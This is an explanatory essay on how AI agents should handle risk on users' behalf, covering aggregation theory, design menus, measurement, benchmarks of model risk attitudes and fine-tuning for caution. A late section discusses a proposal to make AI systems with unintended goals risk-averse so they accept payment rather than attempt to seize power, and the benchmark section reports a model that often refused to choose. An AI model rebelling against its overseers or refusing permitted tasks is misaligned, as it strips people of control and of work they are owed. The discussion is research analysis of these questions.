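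A chooser who adds up people's welfare in each outcome before allowing for risk is indifferent between these policies, but one who first works out what each policy is worth to each person, then adds up, must choose the policy both people prefer. Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes supports the second method, but that this method conflicts with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what one should do. The second method also requires a fixed group of people, because someone who exists only in some outcomes has no valuation of the whole gamble. This requirement matters more for policies about the distant future than for an agent's existing users.

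A developer therefore cannot avoid the problem by finding users with the same attitude to risk. If that attitude is cautious in Buchak's sense, it still matters whether the developer applies it to each user's prospects separately or to everyone's combined results.

### Which user is better off

Choosing a policy for many users often involves judging which of them are worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, show that even this judgement is difficult when people differ in their attitudes to risk. They consider three principles:

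- someone who is at least as well off as another person in every state is at least as well off overall
- each person's own preferences determine which of two prospects is better for them
- risk attitudes do not affect how well off someone is when nothing is uncertain

No ranking can satisfy all three. Suppose Ann and Bob each face an even chance of 10 units or nothing, decided by the same coin toss. They are equally well off whichever way the coin lands, so they should be equally well off before the toss. But Ann considers her gamble as good as a sure 2.5 units and Bob considers his as good as a sure 7.5, and a person with a sure 7.5 is better off than one with a sure 2.5.

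The principle about risk attitudes is hard to reject. Cibinel asks whether someone who cared only about a stranger's welfare would rather learn that the stranger was cautious and in less pain or risk-seeking and in more pain. Less pain clearly seems the better news. But if risk attitudes affected how well off people are, the two pieces of news would sometimes be equally good.

Fleurbaey and Zuber show that an evaluator who gives up statewise dominance instead must compare people by their certainty equivalents. An adviser who measures results by each client's certainty equivalent, as in the earlier examples, already does this. If Ann's gamble paid 11 or 1 instead of 10 or 0, it would be worth 3.5 to her. Oddly, she would still count as much worse off than Bob, even though she was certain to end up with more. A developer who compensated the users with the worst prospects would pay Ann before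 the toss and regret it afterwards, whatever the result.

### Giving everyone the average attitude

Economists often start from a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If everyone maximises expected utility, and society's ranking of policies also maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome says the standard objection is that these utilities may not measure well-being. If they also reflect people's attitudes to taking risks with their well-being, adding them up leads back to the Risk-Priority View, which counts Ann's and Bob's welfare differently even when nothing is uncertain.

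Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, argues that Harsanyi also makes a hidden assumption. The theorem settles only how society ranks policies. Treating the sum of utilities as a measure of social welfare also requires assuming that a risky policy is exactly as good as a sure one with the same average social welfare. Society is then neutral about risk even if every member is cautious. Dietrich's alternative, risk-impartial utilitarianism, adds up people's welfare in each outcome and then gives society the average of their risk attitudes. It resembles his proposal with Jabarian that a person who is unsure about values should adopt whatever risk attitude she believes is correct.

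Dietrich represents a risk attitude by a number ρ, which is negative for cautious people, zero for neutral ones and positive for risk-seeking ones. The certainty equivalent of a gamble over amounts of welfare w is:

(1/ρ) × ln(average of e^(ρw))

With ρ = −0.2 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob, a 50% chance of 10 units is worth 2.83 to her and 7.17 to him. Both still prefer A to B. But the average of their attitudes is zero, so society is neutral and chooses B, which has an average total of 12 units, against 8 for A. Any other average attitude would also lead to B, because B has the higher total in both states. The proposal keeps society's choices consistent but gives up ex ante Pareto.

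Dietrich's rule can also overrule people who all have the same attitude. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether 100 users like Ann each get 10 units or all get nothing. Each user values the gamble as much as a sure 2.83 units. The total is either 1,000 or zero, and a society with ρ = −0.2 values that as much as a sure total of 3.47. It would therefore rather give every user 0.04 units for sure than take the gamble. An attitude that is moderate when applied to one person's welfare becomes extreme when applied to a total a hundred times as large. A developer could avoid this by applying the average attitude to the average result per user, which gives 2.83 again, but Dietrich doesn't define the rule that way.

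A collective attitude could be required to respect unanimous preferences and to become more cautious when the members do. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proves that under these requirements, as long as each person's ranking of sure outcomes stays fixed, society's ranking of risky options must always be identical to that of one particular individual, however cautious the others become. A developer who wants a compromise that grows more cautious as users do therefore has to let it override some preferences that all users share.

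### One setting for a mixed group

Ann and Bob's dilemma arises because A and B put the risk on different users. A developer who has to treat everyone alike has a different problem, because cautious users (like Ann) and bold users (like Bob) seldom prefer the same setting. Suppose the agent can either get every user the same sure amount or toss a separate coin for each user, who gets 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. The table shows how small the sure amount must be before the developer should gamble.

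| How the developer decides | Equal numbers of cautious and bold users | Three cautious users for every bold one |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up results and is neutral about the total | below 5 | below 5 |
| Adds up what the gamble is worth to each user | below 5 | below 3.75 |
| Adopts the average attitude, with ρ = −0.2 or 0.2 for each user | below 5 | below 3.80 |
| Keeps complaints as small as possible | below 5 | below 2.50 |
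| Adds up users' valuations, with extra weight on the lowest | below 3.75 | below 2.81 |
| Squares probabilities behind the veil of ignorance | below 2.50 | below 2.50 |
| Acts only on unanimous preferences | below 2.50 | below 2.50 |

In the complaint figures, a missed gain counts as much as an equal loss. A developer who thought losses gave people more to complain about would gamble less often. Behind the veil, the proportion of bold users makes no difference, because the chooser sets aside everyone's actual attitude. The result is the same as if the developer applied Buchak's Risk Principle for strangers to every user, with Ann's attitude as the limit of what is reasonable. The Unanimity Rule recommends the sure amount only if that amount is above 7.5, and gives no advice if it is between 2.5 and 7.5.

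If the sure amount is 4 and the two kinds of user are equally common, four of these methods recommend gambling. If three quarters of users are cautious, which is within the range Holt and Laury found for choices about money, only neutrality about the total still recommends it. The developer's decision then depends largely on the moral proxy problem, because an agent acting for its designer has a reason to be neutral that an agent acting for its users lacks. If the sure amount is 3 instead, adding up users' valuations and adopting their average attitude also favour the gamble, while keeping complaints small and giving extra weight to the lowest valuations favour the sure amount. The developer then has to decide how much a bold user's missed gain should count against a cautious user's loss.

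## What a developer can do: fix the attitude, offer a menu or follow the user

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways a developer can set an agent's risk attitude. At one end, the agent copies each user's attitude, whatever it is. At the other, a single agent has one attitude for everyone and for every kind of decision. In between, the developer can copy users' attitudes only within limits, start from a default and move partway towards each user's attitude, assign attitudes by demographic group, sell a menu of agents with fixed attitudes, or vary the attitude only with the stakes and subject of the decision.

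They group these arrangements around two models, the proxy agent and the off-the-shelf tool. A proxy agent represents its user, as an attorney does, so it should take the risks the user would take. An agent that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name misrepresents that person if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. An off-the-shelf tool only has to bring about good results. Its developer sets its risk attitude and publishes its track record, and users decide whether to use it. The proxy model makes most sense if people value safety or daring in itself, and the tool model if a risk attitude is just a strategy for getting other things.

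Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool model, because developers cannot yet measure users' attitudes well and some users would want reckless agents. They point out that deciding how far to defer to users is itself risky. Following users closely may please them but help the reckless ones do harm, while fixing the attitude avoids helping them but may drive away users it does not suit.

### Three bets

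Suppose again that each user faces a choice between one sure unit and an even chance of three, that half the users are risk-neutral and half square probabilities, and that the developer counts each result by what it is worth to the user. As before, a fixed cautious attitude is worth 1 on average and a fixed neutral one 1.125. Fitting the agent to each user would average 1.25 if it never went wrong. If the developer misreads a fraction e of each group, the average falls to:

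1.25 − 0.375e

Fitting therefore beats both fixed attitudes on average if the developer misreads fewer than a third of users. For a developer who considers one user at a time, the table shows how this limit changes with the developer's aim.

| What the developer aims for | Better fixed attitude | Fitting is better if the error rate is |
|---|---|---|
| The highest average valuation | neutral | below 33% |
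| The best valuation, with m(p) = p² | cautious | below 28% |
| The least mismatch, with m(p) = p² | neutral | below 28% |
| The highest possible minimum valuation | cautious | never (equal at zero) |
| The smallest possible maximum mismatch | neutral | zero |

Moderate caution in choosing a risk attitude hardly changes the case for fitting. It has more effect on which fixed attitude the developer falls back on if fitting is too inaccurate. Only the most extreme caution rules out fitting whenever there is any chance of error.

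With many users, independent misreadings average out, so moderately cautious developers also end up with a limit of about a third. But if a shared cause, such as a badly worded questionnaire, makes everybody look cautious, the developer will unintentionally fix the cautious attitude for everyone.

A menu lets users choose a risk attitude for themselves, so the developer is assuming that they will understand the options. Clatterbuck and colleagues use pension plans as their example. According to one investment company's figures for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14.0 per cent, a moderate one returned 9.4 per cent with a maximum loss of 32.3 per cent, and an aggressive one returned 10.0 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. An ordinary investor can easily understand these figures. But they cover a single historical period,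 in which everyone who held the same portfolio would have had the same result, so they are little guide to how else the aggressive portfolio might have turned out.

The menu also has limits, since none of the three portfolios is all shares or all bonds. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask whether it would be responsible to sell an assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Such limits, or guardrails, deny users with extreme attitudes something they want, but they cap the harm an agent can do. They can be added to fitting too, so that a misreading never produces a reckless agent. A developer who is cautious about the worst results will favour narrow limits, while a neutral developer will exclude an attitude only if its average harm, including to bystanders, outweighs its value to the people who want it.

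### The developer's own attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues find it "exceedingly plausible" that a well-designed agent should respect its developer's attitude to risk as well as its user's. Developers share responsibility for what their agents do, and can lose money and reputation when things go wrong. Human professionals also have some say over the risks they help clients take. A financial adviser cannot stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but does not have to help him.

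A developer's attitude to risk is hard to distinguish from its incentives, however. Suppose a risk-neutral company earns a tenth of whatever its agent makes for a user, and courts make it pay half of any shortfall below the sure unit. It earns 0.1 from the sure unit but loses an average of 0.1 on the gamble, because it earns 0.15 and pays 0.25 in damages on average. It will therefore choose the cautious setting. If it kept a fifth of any gain above one unit and paid for no losses, it would choose the gamble. The company is risk-neutral in both cases, and neither choice depends on what the user wants.

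Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a fatal crash that shows how far a developer's interests can diverge from other people's. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to federal investigators, would probably have prevented the crash. The system Uber used instead delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms, and the car alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's willingness to take that risk gave the pedestrian no reason to accept it. Prosecutors charged only the driver.

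The claim that developers' risk attitudes deserve respect is therefore plausible only for losses that developers bear themselves. A company may refuse to sell an agent that gambles with people's savings because it wants to avoid lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits gives the company a reason to limit the menu, but it does not make the company's preferred risk attitude the right default for users who will bear the results.

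### Finding out how cautious a user is

In Holt and Laury's list of paired lotteries, the safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment is 10 per cent in the first pair and rises to 100 per cent in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, while a more cautious person switches later. A travel agent could offer similar paired choices about long layovers and missed connections.

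Answers to such questions are unstable. Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious when the money was real, and their caution increased with the stakes only in that case. Other studies have found people much more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury reported that the ranking of participants by caution also changes with the method, so a developer cannot fix the problem by adding a constant to everyone's score.

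Random errors in people's choices cause a further difficulty. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that these errors can lead the more risk-averse of two people to pick the safer lottery less often than the other.

For example, take two users with the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where a higher α means more caution. The first has α = 0.05 and the second has α = 0.2. Each chooses between 50 for sure and an even chance of 20 or 100. Both prefer the sure 50, but by 0.105 units of utility for the first user and only 0.009 for the second, who already gets almost all the possible utility from 20. If their choices are equally noisy (a logistic error with a scale of 0.05), the first picks the sure 50 about 89 per cent of the time and the second only 55 per cent. An agent that measured caution by counting safe choices would wrongly conclude that the second user is less cautious.

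Asking people seems to work better. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite surveys by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, who asked roughly 22,000 people in Germany how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10. Such self-reports helped to predict choices in experiments with real money. Answers about particular areas, such as driving, health and finance, had correlations of about 0.5 with one another, and a single factor accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation. The second figure adds little to the first, because six answers with correlations of exactly 0.5 would produce a factor that accounts for 58 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, answers about one area account for only a quarter of the variation in answers about another. One general question is therefore a reasonable place for an agent to start, but a poor guide to how somebody feels about risk in a particular area, such as her pension.

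Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five classes by their answer to the general question. A travel agent would get the most cautious class to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest class one hour before. The agent would then adjust separately in each area, so that a user's taste for tight connections did not affect her investments. After a bad result, it might tell the user that this had a 20 per cent chance of happening and ask whether she still wanted decisions like that. This is better than asking her to rate the result, which would teach the agent to avoid good gambles that happened to fail.

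Guessing a user's risk attitude from demographic data looks less promising. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models the demographic details of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing and asked the models to predict those people's choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the people showed. Newer models may do better, but errors in one direction do not average out over many users.

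### The attitudes models already have

A developer who never considers risk still gives users an agent with some attitude to it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), which Clatterbuck co-wrote, measured the risk attitudes of recent models. In the basic test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15, with 50 trials for each amount. The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral on this test. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they more often just calculate the expected value. Many also take surprisingly little account of what is at stake, and treat even a scenario with legal constraints as an arithmetic problem.

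Anthropic's models were the exception. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Opus 5 was also less consistent. Its certainty equivalent changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven choices together or separately, which made no difference to the other three leading models in that test. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.) Mikaelson and colleagues worry that models are drifting towards two extremes, stubborn neutrality and excessive refusal. Either would be a poor default, because most users are somewhere in between.

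Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found instead that all twelve of the models they tested were risk-averse, by amounts that varied from one company to another. Their models chose between investments described by an average return and a standard deviation. They had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so they could not write out any calculations. Questions about investment may also prompt the trade-off between risk and return that finance textbooks teach. So a model's attitude seems to depend heavily on the form of the question, as people's attitudes do. An option's position in the list could also change how much a model valued it, though this affected choices only when the options were nearly equal.

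None of these tests can show which attitude a model ought to have. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a model that takes a sure $100 over an even chance of $220 gives the wrong answer, because the task is to maximise expected value. When a user sets that goal, caution is a failure to follow instructions. Cases where the user has set no such goal are harder. It is also unclear how well any of the tests predict what an agent will do with a real budget. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, which reveal little about how models treat small chances of disaster.

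### Giving a model a different attitude

Developers can change a model's attitude to risk by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples. Buchanan and Foster did this with one open model and found that its choices closely matched the degree of caution they aimed for. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose caution an operator can adjust while it is in use. Caution there means avoiding rare, very bad responses rather than declining gambles for users, but a similar method might let one model offer a whole menu of risk attitudes.

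In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing an attitude instead of demonstrating it. They wrote short character descriptions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four open models to behave as though they were always given the description. They aimed for moderate risk aversion, so that an agent would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a sure $5. They trained on 960 open-ended situations and reserved choices between two options with stated odds for testing.

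All four models became more cautious, though not equally. When the questions took a new form, for example with "likely" in place of a number, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, while versions trained directly on lottery questions did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. With the two Gemma models, direct training did at least as well. Statements that described what kind of agent the model was were more effective than rules for particular situations. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

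A developer could ask the model about itself to help check the result, but would still need to test the model's choices. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues studied whether models can describe behaviour they have learned. In the online discussion *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reports that Betley's team needed only 32 examples to make OpenAI's GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. *Looking Inward* (2024) had found that models trained to predict their own behaviour changed their predictions when researchers changed that behaviour. In Dhoot and colleagues' experiments, models that became more cautious generally also described themselves that way. But the Gemma model that overshot shows that a model's description of itself can be right about the direction of the change and still get the degree wrong.

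### Caution for everyone else's sake

Some arguments for cautious agents concern the agents' effects on people other than their users. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if many agents were much bolder than most people, their speculation could drive up prices. Cautious people might then have to take risks they disliked in order to take part, as cautious drivers do on a road where everyone speeds.

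Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and William MacAskill, is about AI systems that turn out to have goals their developers never intended. Suppose such a system has an even chance of seizing a vast fortune by rebelling. If it is risk-neutral about wealth, only an offer of more than half the fortune will stop it. Thornley and MacAskill propose training systems towards the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the system's own wealth in dollars. Extra wealth soon adds almost no utility, so this system would prefer a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the whole fortune. Developers could then afford to pay it to cooperate. More caution is not always safer, because a system that was too cautious would rather steal $10 with near certainty than rely on a larger payment that might not come.

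The proposal does not require caution with users' money. Thornley and MacAskill compare the systems to hedge-fund traders, who are cautious about their own wealth but have bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's. In practice, a system's attitude to its own resources may not stay fully separate from its attitude to users' money. Dhoot and colleagues trained their models to be cautious about their own resources, and some of that caution carried over to choices about another person's money.

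This utility function avoids a problem that undermines many other cautious attitudes. An agent with it makes the same choice however much it already owns and whatever independent risks it faces elsewhere. By Samuelson's theorem, its attitude therefore endorses itself even when the agent considers one choice at a time. Thornley and MacAskill take this as a reason to expect that an AI system would not reason its way out of the attitude. The drawback is that the agent is just as cautious about each of many independent gambles as it is about a single one, even though good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many gambles. If the function is applied to lives saved instead of dollars, with 0.5 in place of 0.01, the agent values an even chance of saving three people at 0.98 lives and a hundred such chances at 98.3 lives. It would therefore choose to save 100 people for certain over taking the hundred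 chances, which would almost surely save more. The attitude makes more sense for an agent's own wealth than for choices it makes on behalf of thousands of people.

Critics of the proposal argue that society may be better off if badly designed systems are bold, because a failed rebellion would be a more convincing warning than a paid confession. They add that cautious systems might wait until they were nearly certain to win. Thornley replied in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* that a system would rebel only if it had a real chance of success, perhaps more than 1 per cent, and that people should not run that risk to get a warning. The first critic agreed that cautious systems would probably be preferable overall but still thought the loss of warnings was a substantial drawback.

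Both sides treat generalisation as a central uncertainty, because developers can train a system on small gambles but not on a real opportunity to seize power. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to enormous ones. They also concede that a very cautious system whose only goal was human welfare might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of catastrophe, and they advise against combining that much caution with that goal. Training for caution is therefore risky too, and someone worried mainly about rebellion has reason to use it as a backup but not to rely on it.

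### What developers publish

Anthropic's constitution for Claude already describes responses as policies that apply to many users, but those passages concern dangerous requests and Claude's own possible errors. They do not settle whether Claude should book a user the cheaper flight with the tight connection. Forethought suggests that companies use such documents to state how risk-averse their systems should be about resources, and that researchers build tests to check whether the systems comply.

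Users choosing an agent would need to know its past results as well as its principles. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend track records modelled on the American rules that make pension plans show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a market index. They also want developers to state which losses the company will take responsibility for. A track record is much easier to provide for a menu than for proxies. Thousands of people may use the same cautious travel agent, so a new customer can see how often earlier customers missed flights. A proxy fitted closely to one person has no such record when that person starts to use it.
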